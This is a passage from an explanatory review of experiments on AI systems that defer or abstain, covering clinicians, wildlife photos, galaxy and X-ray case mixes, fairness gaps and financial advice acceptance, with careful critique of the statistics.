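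A notice can still determine whether deferral is worthwhile. The deferred photographs are much harder than the rest. When the experimental results are weighted by how often the model is right on deferred photographs, people who have not seen its prediction are about 60% accurate, only 2 points better than the model's own 57.7%. A 3.5-point gain from a notice would more than double the benefit of passing these photographs to a person.

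This system's main benefit was saving labour. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would spend at most about three hours a month on the deferred photographs, compared with about 300 hours if they looked at every photograph.

### An experiment with hospital clinicians

A camera-trap model gives one prediction per photograph, which a system can show or hide. Medical software may give several predictions for the same patient and hide only some of them. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were doctors, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

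Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Each description included the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The researchers asked about three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these or none. For each cause, the clinician gave a likelihood from 0 to 100, then chose whether to prescribe the standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD. Panels of at least four physicians had judged the causes from each patient's full medical record, and their judgements served as the right answers.

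The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, each clinician used one of two versions of a decision support tool, assigned at random. One version showed a score for every disease. The other showed only the reliable scores and displayed "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

The researchers chose by hand which scores to hide. From the model's 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, they picked 28 that were mostly wrong. The model was right on 10% of these and 91% of the other 107. Choosing by hand let them study how clinicians respond to a deferral without the complication of a system that often chooses badly which predictions to hide. Real systems cannot identify their wrong predictions so accurately.

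Jabbour and colleagues later revised the paper and gave it a new title. The revision gives these estimates for the 28 conditions with unreliable predictions:

| Measure | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
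| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the AI's wrong predictions clearly led them to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more necessary ones. Hiding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment almost back to the level without AI, but did not do the same for missed treatments. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 necessary treatments when they worked without AI and 42 after a deferral notice.

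Two systems with the same overall accuracy can do different amounts of harm, because missed cases and false alarms have different consequences. An unnecessary course of antibiotics has its own risks, but a patient with pneumonia who gets no antibiotics may get worse quickly. Bondi and colleagues divided their results by whether the model was right, not by whether an animal was present, so their analysis does not show whether the notice reduced missed animals, false alarms or both.

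### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The evidence that the notice lowered overall accuracy is weak. For treatment decisions, the difference between 62% (95% confidence interval 47% to 75%) and 55% (40% to 69%) was not statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy, the prespecified main outcome, recovered almost completely, to 62% against a baseline of 63%.

The 55% also fits poorly with the error rates. After a deferral notice, clinicians gave 58% of needed treatments and withheld 59% of unneeded ones, so their share of correct decisions should be between 58% and 59%. The fall from 62% may therefore have been closer to 3 or 4 points than 7. The mismatch probably arises because the percentages are estimates from statistical models instead of simple counts.

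The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but it is harder to interpret because every clinician judged the patients without AI first. Fatigue or haste later in the survey could also have led clinicians to miss more treatments. The comparison between the two versions of the tool avoids this problem because clinicians were randomly assigned to a version. In that comparison, hiding wrong predictions greatly reduced unnecessary treatment and left missed treatments unchanged.

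The August 2025 version of the paper gave different accuracy figures: 66% without AI, 56% with inaccurate predictions shown and 64% with them hidden. It emphasised that accuracy had largely recovered, whereas the revision emphasises that treatment decisions recovered only partly. Both versions report that missed treatments rose. The earlier one put the increase at 35%, which matches the relative increase from 31% to 42%.

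Jabbour and colleagues also compared subgroups, but the analysis was exploratory and the study was too small to test differences between them. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used decision support tools in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% after a deferral notice. Among the 78 who had used them, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. Clinicians might learn from experience what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and had a higher proportion of men and doctors, and any of these differences might explain the smaller rise.

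Hiding wrong predictions raised accuracy by 13 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners but by only 2 points among doctors. If doctors were simply better at handling deferrals, their accuracy should have recovered more, which complicates that explanation. The margins of error are wide, so this result and the earlier subgroup result could both be due to chance.

Even if the rise in missed treatments is real, clinicians may have decided best overall with the tool that deferred. On the 107 conditions with mostly accurate predictions, they made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% with the tool that showed everything and 83% with the tool that deferred. Combining these figures with those for the 28 unreliable conditions gives overall accuracies of about 73%, 75% and 77%. This rough calculation assumes that clinicians did not improve merely through practice.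 It also treats a missed treatment as no worse than an unnecessary one, though a hospital might consider it worse.

### People who did not know that a machine had chosen their cases

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) compared people who knew about a deferral with people who did not. The 196 participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as airplanes, bears and boats. The researchers had trained the AI model with a method called learning to defer, so it passed a picture to a person when it predicted that the person would be more confident than it was.

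One group classified pictures drawn at random. A second classified pictures that the model had passed to people, and knew this. A third classified pictures selected in the same way, but did not know that a model had selected them ("hidden delegation"). The second and third groups were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than the first. Knowing about the delegation made no detectable difference to accuracy or satisfaction.

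The model had picked pictures that suited people, so their higher accuracy does not show that they judged any given picture better. The comparison between the informed and uninformed groups is more useful here, and its result is consistent with the independence assumption. However, if the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 65 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the 3.5 points in the wildlife study. Bondi and colleagues compared the same people under all four conditions, which makes small effects easier to detect.

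Hemmer and colleagues also found that an increase in self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to complete a task, could account for the gains in accuracy and satisfaction. People did equally well without knowing about the delegation, so the gains probably came from the selection of pictures, not from any compliment implied by the notice. It is also hard to tell whether greater confidence made people more accurate or whether easier pictures made them both more accurate and more confident.

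The result may not apply to systems that defer the cases they find hardest. People will often succeed when they receive pictures that people usually classify correctly. If they receive only blurred or unusual ones, they will often fail, and the growth in confidence that Hemmer and colleagues found would be less likely.

### Why did one notice help and the other do harm?

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who read the notice inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because they did not measure how long people looked at each photograph. It is reasonable for their task, since an animal on the horizon is easy to miss at a glance but may be visible to someone who keeps looking.

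Working harder may not help a clinician who finds a case difficult because the evidence conflicts. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the patients as slightly more difficult when the tool deferred, with an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI. If this made them work harder, they still missed treatments. The median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes in the group whose tool deferred and 19 minutes in the other group. This is weak evidence about effort, because the tool could hide predictions for only three of the nine patients.

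Jabbour and colleagues propose instead that clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. They had tried to prevent this by requiring every clinician in the group to answer a question about what a deferral meant before using the tool. Clinicians could not continue until they chose the answer that the model might or might not think the patient had the condition. But someone who chooses the right answer once may not apply it when a blank appears between two scores. Software often alerts doctors only when something is wrong, so they may be used to treating the absence of an alert as reassurance.

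The rate of missed treatments gives this explanation some support. When a patient had one of the 28 conditions, the wrong prediction would usually have been that the disease was unlikely. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the tool hid such predictions (42%) as when it showed them (41%). But if clinicians took a blank to mean "no disease", they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, and they did not (41% with a blank, 40% without AI). The estimates for unnecessary diagnoses were slightly lower than without AI, which fits the explanation better, but the difference was too small to settle the matter.

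Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew clinicians' attention. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the tool shows a high score for pneumonia but defers on heart failure. The doctor may treat the pneumonia and not consider the heart failure any further. Jabbour and colleagues relate this to availability bias, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. It would explain why clinicians missed treatments even though they understood the notice. It would also explain why the wildlife notice did no such harm, since a photograph had no other prediction.

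That last difference may matter most for design. When the wildlife system deferred without showing its prediction, people had to judge the whole photograph themselves, whereas the medical tool left clinicians with part of an answer. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that findings about systems with one output do not transfer directly to systems with several. Their study supports caution about this, but it doesn't show that the number of outputs caused the different results, because the two experiments also differed in the participants' expertise, the wording of the notice and the comparison with unaided work. The mix of cases can also affect accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received.

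Researchers have tested only some of these explanations. Bondi and colleagues showed experimentally that seeing a wrong prediction lowers accuracy, and Hemmer and colleagues measured self-efficacy. None of the three experiments varied how much effort people made, how they interpreted a blank or how many other predictions were on the screen. Few studies seem to have directly tested the effect of telling people about a deferral. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), in its summary of empirical work on deferral, cites Bondi and colleagues' experiment for this effect but no replication.

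A system could avoid the notice by withholding its prediction silently. In the wildlife study, the photographs with no message came close to this, and people were less accurate on them than on those with a notice. In Hemmer and colleagues' study, omitting the notice made no difference. Jabbour and colleagues did not include a group whose tool hid predictions without saying so, so they could not separate the effect of the notice from that of seeing only some of the scores. Hiding a score unnoticed would be hard with their tool, because a clinician who usually sees three scores will notice when there are only two and will have to guess why.

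## Does it matter which cases are left to people?

Deferral changes the kind of work people do as well as the amount. A radiologist who reads every scan sees mostly ordinary ones. If a model handles the scans it can classify with confidence, she sees only the uncertain ones, and a condition may be much more or less common in those scans than in patients generally. In experiments, the selection of cases has made people either much more or much less accurate. It also determines which patients, borrowers or students have to wait for a person.

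### Rare conditions among the deferred cases

A model has few examples of rare cases to learn from, so it tends to be unsure about them and pass them on. *Too Much of the Same*, by Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), measured this tendency in a model that checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung that can make it collapse. The rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images.

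Pesenti and colleagues compared three deferral methods, each set to defer about 10% of all X-rays. Selective prediction deferred 48.3% of the X-rays in the rarer class, compared with 46% for a method that compares the model's confidence with a forecast of human accuracy and 38.1% for one that trains the model and its deferral rule together. If that class was as rare in the test images as in the training images, each method deferred only about 9% of the other X-rays.

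On the same assumption, between 12% and 16% of the deferred X-rays would show a pneumothorax, compared with about 3% of all X-rays. People therefore saw a more balanced set than if they had read every X-ray, although most of the deferred ones still showed no pneumothorax.

Deferral can also leave people with a lopsided set of cases even when the full set is evenly mixed. Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class from collections of galaxy images and tweets, then retrained the models. When the training data included plenty of examples of that class, it made up about half of the deferred cases. When there were few examples, it made up about 90% of the deferred tweets under all three methods. For galaxies, it made up about 90% under two methods and 67% under the third, which forecasts human accuracy. This suggests that the most lopsided sets arise when a type of case is rare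 in the training data but common where the system is used, as when a hospital treats many more elderly patients than the hospital that supplied the data.

### An experiment with lopsided sets of galaxies

To find out how such sets affect people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade gradually from the centre, while non-smooth ones show structure such as spiral arms. The researchers told participants that an AI model had left these images to a person. The images did come from cases a model had deferred, but the researchers had removed poor or highly ambiguous ones.

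One group saw 75 smooth and 75 non-smooth galaxies, another saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth ones, and a third saw the reverse. All three groups' images came from the same two pools, so harder images in one group are unlikely to explain the results. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
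|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages. Compared with the balanced group, both lopsided groups were significantly less accurate on the more common kind of galaxy (p < 0.001). They were more accurate on the rarer kind, but this gain was statistically significant only for non-smooth galaxies.

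Sets made up mostly of one kind of galaxy don't seem to have made people much worse at telling the two kinds apart. With both kinds weighted equally, average accuracy was between 72% and 75% in every group, with no statistically significant overall difference (p = 0.735). Accuracy on all images still fell by about 10 points, because people's mistakes shifted to the more common kind.

### Missing rare targets or doubting a long run

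Two known psychological effects could distort how people judge a lopsided set, and they predict opposite mistakes. One, the prevalence effect, is the tendency to miss targets when they make up no more than about 10% of what people search through. According to Pesenti and colleagues, researchers have found it in laboratories, in simulated baggage checks with airport security staff and in breast cancer screening. This effect would have made people in the galaxy experiment worse at recognising the 15 rare galaxies, but they were better at it.

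The test-taker's effect comes from research on multiple-choice exams. Students expect the correct answers to be scattered, so a student who has chosen B four times in a row may doubt a fifth B and change it. Someone who has called many galaxies smooth in a row may likewise begin to call smooth ones non-smooth. Pesenti and colleagues favour this explanation because it would cause mistakes on the more common kind of galaxy, which is what the experiment found.

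The published accuracies imply that people whose set was 90% smooth called about 57% of the images smooth. They would have called about 67% smooth if they had been as accurate on each kind of image as the balanced group. People whose set was mostly non-smooth called about 61% of the images non-smooth, compared with an expected 73%. Both groups' answers were closer to an even split than the balanced group's accuracy would predict. The instructions may have encouraged this by showing six examples of each kind.

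Pesenti and colleagues also looked at participants' switches from one answer to the other. Switches were more often wrong after a longer run of identical answers in the lopsided groups, but not in the balanced group. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and do not consider it conclusive.

The lower accuracy of switches after long runs is weaker evidence for the test-taker's effect than it looks, because it would appear even if people ignored runs. In a set that is 90% smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, and a switch to "non-smooth" is usually wrong because few of the galaxies are non-smooth. Short runs are more often runs of "non-smooth", and a switch back to "smooth" is nearly always right. If each answer is independent of the one before, a rough calculation from the published accuracies gives switches that are right 64% of the time after a single answer but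 only 43% after a run of five. The shift towards an even split is better evidence for the effect, but people may also have compared each galaxy with the ones they had just seen, so that a faint irregularity stood out more after many smooth galaxies.

A radiologist might respond differently because she knows pneumothorax is rare. She wouldn't expect it in half of her cases, so a long run of healthy lungs should surprise her less. The prevalence effect, which does occur in trained staff, could be the greater danger for her. Deferral might even reduce it, since pneumothorax would appear in more than 10% of the deferred X-rays, compared with about 3% of all X-rays. Nobody seems to have tested this. Which effect is stronger matters because the prevalence effect leads to missed illness, whereas the test-taker's effect in a mostly healthy set leads to false alarms.

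Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven, or designing deferral rules that account for the effect of that mix. A warning would be easy to add, but it could backfire if it misled people about the proportions.

### When people receive cases that suit them

In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people were right on 84.5% of the pictures that a model had selected for them when they knew about the delegation, and on 83.7% when they did not. People who received random pictures were right on 67.1%. Average satisfaction with the task in these three conditions was 3.65, 3.62 and 3.35, respectively, on a five-point scale.

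The model would have been right on only 60% of the pictures it left to people. Together, the person and the model got 80.0% of all the pictures right, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the model deferred about 17% of the pictures. People found those pictures easier than the rest, so the cases that are hardest for a model aren't always the hardest for people.

A likely reason this result was so much better than the one with galaxies is that Hemmer and colleagues' pictures were spread evenly over 16 classes, so long runs of one answer would have been unusual. The choice of algorithm does not explain the difference, because Hemmer and colleagues used the method that forecasts human accuracy, which Pesenti and colleagues found can also produce lopsided sets.

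The two experiments also made different comparisons. Pesenti and colleagues varied only the proportions, whereas Hemmer and colleagues' result includes the benefit of easier pictures. A model could therefore pick cases that people handle well but still lose some of the benefit by sending too many of one kind.

Deferral can also work when a model gives people the cases in which it has low confidence. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a summary of image classification experiments, reports that this arrangement gave the best results of those tested. People who chose which images to hand to the AI did badly because they misjudged which ones were difficult.

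### People who receive only hard cases

Suppose a dermatologist judges 1,000 moles and is right on 90% of them, but on only 70% of the 200 hardest. Working alone, she makes 100 mistakes. If a model handles the other 800, she makes 60 mistakes, but her error rate rises from 10% to 30% although her skill hasn't changed. A manager who compares her error rate with last year's could conclude that she has become careless.

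The clinic might then use the time it has saved to send her hard cases from four other clinics. She would again judge 1,000 moles, but she would make 300 mistakes and have no easy cases in between. The number of cases is a poor measure of her workload once a model has removed the easy ones. Hard cases may also take longer and be more tiring, and she may lose her sense of what an ordinary mole looks like. Workplace evidence on these effects appears to be scarce. The experiments by Hemmer and colleagues and by Pesenti and colleagues each took about ten minutes, so they can't show the effects of doing this work for months.

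Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, points out that learning to defer normally assigns each case to the best person for it, as if everyone had unlimited time. If one member of a team is better than the rest at everything, the method sends her every case until she has no time left, including many that her colleagues could have handled. Leitão argues that she should ideally receive only the cases on which her colleagues are most likely to be wrong. This would use her skill well, but it would also give her an unbroken series of the hardest cases.

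Leitão describes a further problem when developers train a model and its deferral rule together. The model learns to do well on the cases it keeps but learns little about those it defers. If several doctors are ill, the model cannot reliably take over their cases, so the remaining staff have to do more or patients have to wait. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes limits on people's workload into account. Such limits can cap the number of cases, but that alone does not make the cases less demanding.

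### Confident mistakes and unequal deferral

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy but widen the accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reported this for five image and text datasets. One contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around a lung. Doctors often drain this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

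Abstention helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 patients with fluid but no tube, and it has low confidence in 30 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. If it abstains on those 40 patients, 30 of its remaining 60 answers are wrong, so its accuracy on the patients it still answers for falls from 60% to 50%. A doctor sees the 40 low-confidence cases, but nobody checks the 30 confident mistakes.

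Jones and colleagues found an effect of this kind when a model identified hair colour in photographs of faces. As the model abstained more often, its accuracy on the worst-served group fell. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

In the fifth collection, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the model answered only half of the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The groups in this collection were types of sentence rather than people, so the result shows a statistical mechanism more than a social harm.

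Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for each group. But the developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, and that information is often missing.

A group can also suffer because a model defers its cases too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a bank that sends loan applications to its staff when the model's prediction is uncertain. Predictions are more likely to be uncertain for people from groups with little history in the bank's data. These applicants then wait longer, and their outcome depends more on which loan officer they get, even if they are as creditworthy as applicants whose cases aren't deferred. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how the disadvantage could arise but not how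 large it is.

Deferral rates alone do not prove whether a system is fair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will do on mathematics questions. The models abstained on about 20% of cases overall and on 19% to 22% for each gender. The rate was 15% to 18% for school years 5 to 8, but 22% to 29% for years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the difference to older students' harder questions and does not consider it unfair. This is plausible, but comparing older and younger students on equally hard questions would test it better. The similar rates for girls and boys also do not show whether the models were confidently wrong more often about one gender, which is the harm that Jones and colleagues found.

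Deferral can also reduce unfairness. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a model that rejects predictions it identifies as uncertain or unfair so that a person can review them. This works only if the person is fairer than the model. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi describe an earlier study in which participants associated Black defendants with a higher risk than the model did. Passing more of those defendants' cases to such people would have made the decisions less fair. The learning-to-defer method in *Predict Responsibly*, by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, accounts for the next decision-maker's possible biases.

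### When it is better to wait for a person

A slower human decision may be better for the person whose case is deferred. A loan applicant whose income looks odd to a model may be glad to explain it to someone. Sargeant and colleagues warn about unequal delays but accept that waiting for human review is not bad in itself. In sentencing, they treat a judge's unaided decision as the normal standard, so a defendant whose case the model defers gets the same kind of decision that every defendant would get without the model.

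Learning to defer compares the person with the model, and that comparison should also include the harm caused by waiting for the person. If a dermatologist would be right about 70% of the deferred moles and the model about 60%, waiting is worthwhile as long as it does less than a tenth as much harm as a wrong decision. A week's wait would easily meet this condition for most patients, but a wait of several months might not if the mole is a melanoma. If the dermatologist is no more accurate than the model on these moles, even a short wait makes the patient worse off.

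Both the gain in accuracy and the harm from waiting can differ between groups. If most of the deferred cases come from one group, its members do most of the waiting, and a long queue may also lead staff to hurry through those cases and lose the accuracy that justified the delay. A bank could hire more reviewers to shorten the queue. It could also check whether the model's uncertainty about the group is justified. Sargeant and colleagues point out that high uncertainty sometimes comes from a modelling error that the developer can correct. Correcting it would spare some applicants the wait for a reviewer.

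## How does abstaining on some questions affect the use of advice on others?

A system that abstains on some questions still gives advice on others, which people can follow or ignore. Nahar and colleagues found that people dislike refusals, but they did not test whether refusals change how people use later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Abstention seems to have made people who considered themselves experts more willing to follow later advice, and it may have made other people less willing.

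### Eight financial decisions

The researchers recruited 600 adults in the United States and analysed the results of 455. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. For each, they chose one of four or five options, read a message from an AI adviser, and then kept or changed their choice, but they never learned whether they were right.

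One group received a recommendation on every task. For the other group, the adviser abstained on two tasks chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and displayed only "No advice available." On the last two tasks, the adviser always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, for both groups, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

The adviser could always do this because each task had two good options. In one task, participants compared five risk-free investments. One paid 5% compounded once a year and another paid 4.94% compounded twice a year, so both yielded about 5.00%, while the other three yielded less than 4.91%. If a participant chose one of the good options, the adviser could recommend the other and still be right. Every recommendation in both groups was therefore correct, so the abstaining adviser could not have gained trust by making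 fewer mistakes. A real system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong would also give better advice on average, a benefit the experiment deliberately excluded.

Before the tasks, participants rated their own financial skill on three statements, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment." The researchers classed the 115 people with the highest ratings as having high perceived expertise. On the first two tasks, before they saw any advice, this group's average confidence was 75 out of 100, compared with 56 for the other 340 participants. They were only slightly more accurate, giving the right answer about 79% of the time, compared with 74%.

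### How people treated later advice

The table shows results for the last two tasks, except for mental effort, which participants rated after finishing all eight.

| Measure | Self-rated experts: some abstention | Self-rated experts: constant advice | Others: some abstention | Others: constant advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | 53.3% | 38.2% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| First answer right | 71% | 65% | 60% | 61% |
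| Final answer right | 87% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| Confidence in the advice (0–100) | 76 | 78 | 65 | 69 |
| Mental effort (1–5) | 2.14 | 2.64 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

When people always received advice, self-rated experts accepted recommendations about half as often as the others. This fits earlier research that Wolczynski and colleagues review, in which professional forecasters and experienced radiologists often rejected advice that would have improved their judgements. In that research, people discounted advice mainly because they were confident in their own competence.

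Abstention had significantly different effects on self-rated experts and other participants (p = 0.016). This difference is better supported than the size of the change in either group. The 15.1-point rise among self-rated experts has a p-value of about 0.07, according to a rough calculation from the standard errors of the simplest model. The 5.3-point fall among the others was not statistically significant in the main models.

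When the researchers divided participants by the accuracy of their first answers instead of their self-ratings, they found no significant difference in the effect of abstention between the groups. The difference between self-rated experts and other participants depended on the cutoff for expertise. With lower cutoffs, which counted more people as experts, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. It was largest with the highest cutoff, but only 30 people were above that cutoff.

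Accepting more advice is useful only if it improves decisions. On the last two tasks, self-rated experts gave more right final answers after abstention (87%, compared with 78% without it), but 6 points of that gap already existed in their first answers. Abstention also had a direct drawback, because it withheld correct advice on two earlier tasks. Over the last six tasks, self-rated experts were right about 84% of the time with abstention and 83% without it, while the other participants were right about 84% of the time with it and 92% without it. A system that withheld mostly wrong advice would do better, but these results show how much accuracy people can lose when a system abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

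### A decline prevented

Self-rated experts did not accept much more of the adviser's advice after it abstained. The change was larger among those who received constant advice, who began to accept less of it. Wolczynski and colleagues compared acceptance before and after the first of the two tasks on which the groups were treated differently, using only tasks on which the participant's first answer was wrong.

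| Self-rated experts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser abstained on two tasks | 60.6% | 67.2% |
| Adviser always gave advice | 56.7% | 41.4% |

The gap between the groups widened by about 22 points, and about 15 of those came from the fall under constant advice. The result is therefore more accurately described as preventing a decline than as producing a gain.

The evidence for the decline is weak, however. The comparison uses only 182 judgements, and the fall in acceptance under constant advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The last two tasks also came from a separate set of scenarios, which participants found harder. Between the first two tasks and the last two, self-rated experts' confidence in the advice fell by 6 to 9 points in both groups. The later advice may have been less convincing, which would make the fall in acceptance weaker evidence that people tire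 of constant advice.

### Did abstention save mental effort?

Wolczynski and colleagues propose that self-rated experts find it tiring to compare each recommendation with their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. Less confident people may not get this rest, because they still have to solve the problem and now have no help.

The effort ratings fit this account. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding." Self-rated experts reported about a fifth less effort when the adviser sometimes abstained, while the others reported the same effort either way.

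The saving in effort explains only a small part of the difference in acceptance. The researchers estimate that this saving raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), about 15% of the 15.1-point gap. They also report that abstention had almost no remaining effect once they accounted for effort. But their model estimated a single remaining effect for all participants, so a fall among the others could have cancelled out a rise among self-rated experts.

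The researchers also measured effort only after the tasks. Rejecting most of the advice might have made a participant remember the adviser as tiring, so low acceptance could have led to high effort ratings instead of the reverse. Wolczynski and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with the proposed mechanism but do not prove it.

### Abstention or fewer contradictions?

The two groups also differed in how often the adviser disagreed with them. On the two tasks where one adviser abstained, the other always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Over the first six tasks, the adviser that never abstained disagreed with participants 3.05 times on average, compared with 1.02 times for the adviser that sometimes abstained.

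Some of these disagreements were pointless. A participant who had correctly worked out that two investments both yield 5% would gain nothing from advice to swap one for the other, and after seeing such advice once or twice, she might reasonably take the adviser less seriously. The benefit among self-rated experts could therefore have come from sparing them pointless advice, and abstention might not help if it replaced advice they found useful.

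Wolczynski and colleagues looked for this effect among the 55 self-rated experts who received constant advice. Those who had experienced more disagreements with the adviser were no less likely to accept advice later. However, everyone in this group experienced two disagreements by design, and any others arose when the adviser corrected a participant's poor choice. The test therefore mostly compares people who received more or fewer useful corrections, and it provides little evidence about the effect of pointless ones.

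### Who remained and what they had read

The researchers excluded 145 of the 600 recruits for failing prespecified checks. In one check, participants had to say whether their adviser would always give advice or only sometimes, so the correct answer depended on their group. This left 213 people in the group that always received advice and 242 in the group that sometimes did. If each group began with about 300 people, the first lost 29% and the second 19%. The remaining groups had similar self-ratings, confidence and initial accuracy, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

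The instructions also presented abstention as a deliberate benefit, saying that the adviser would make a recommendation only when it would be "highly valuable" and that its advice reflected high confidence. But the researchers had chosen the tasks for abstention at random. People who receive no explanation, or who read that the system is unsure, may react differently.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the instructions alone did not cause the effect, because self-rated experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention. That comparison is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one that appeared later. The fall among the other participants is better evidence against a simple effect of the wording, since they had read the same favourable description, but it may be due to chance.

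### Does rarer advice carry more weight?

An earlier experiment found a larger increase in acceptance. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Participants made a prediction for each of 50 defendants, and some then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. When the algorithm's prediction differed from theirs, people who always saw it switched to exactly that prediction 30.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for people who saw it for only a random subset of defendants.

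Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect but acknowledge that the way they presented the advice could explain part of the gap. In the group that received advice at random, people who received it less often were also more likely to follow it (correlation −0.23). Scarcity may not fully explain this correlation either, because the system gave no advice when a person's prediction already matched the algorithm's. People who tended to agree with the algorithm therefore received less advice, and they may also have found it easier to accept.

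Higher acceptance did not make the random group more accurate overall. On a score where 1 is perfect, people averaged 0.719 with no advice, 0.755 with random advice and 0.770 with constant advice. They did better, at 0.781, when the system gave advice only where it estimated that the advice would improve on their prediction. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that abstention raised self-rated experts' confidence in the advice, which does not support the idea that people value advice more because it is rare.

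Constant advice can also change the judgements people make before they see it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people working without advice predicted zero risk in 10.5% of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero. People who always saw its predictions came to predict zero only about 2% of the time, while those who received selective advice still did so 11% of the time. Abstention may therefore help people keep making useful predictions that the algorithm does not make.

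### What alert fatigue adds

Hospitals have long had a similar problem called alert fatigue, in which doctors tend to ignore software warnings about drug interactions or reminders about tests when there are too many. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue as evidence that experts gradually stop using advice, but it is stronger evidence that the number of alerts matters than that use declines over time.

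Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. Only acceptance of the reminder for flu vaccination, which is seasonal, peaked early and then dropped. The study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways.

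Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. People may tire of some messages and not others, perhaps depending on how useful each message is.

Evidence on removing alerts is mixed too. In one hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Retiring those alerts raised the average quality of the rest, so pharmacists could have accepted a larger share without treating any particular alert differently. Wolczynski and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping all advice correct. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted that they dismissed alerts without reading them, but removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed.

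Missing information can also be tiring. Some hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described fatigue when the software lacked a relevant alert and they had to search for the information themselves. The less confident participants in the financial experiment may have felt something similar when the adviser abstained. A system could account for such differences by advising some people more often than others. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents an algorithm that considers which advice a person is likely to reject.

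### Can people learn what abstention means?

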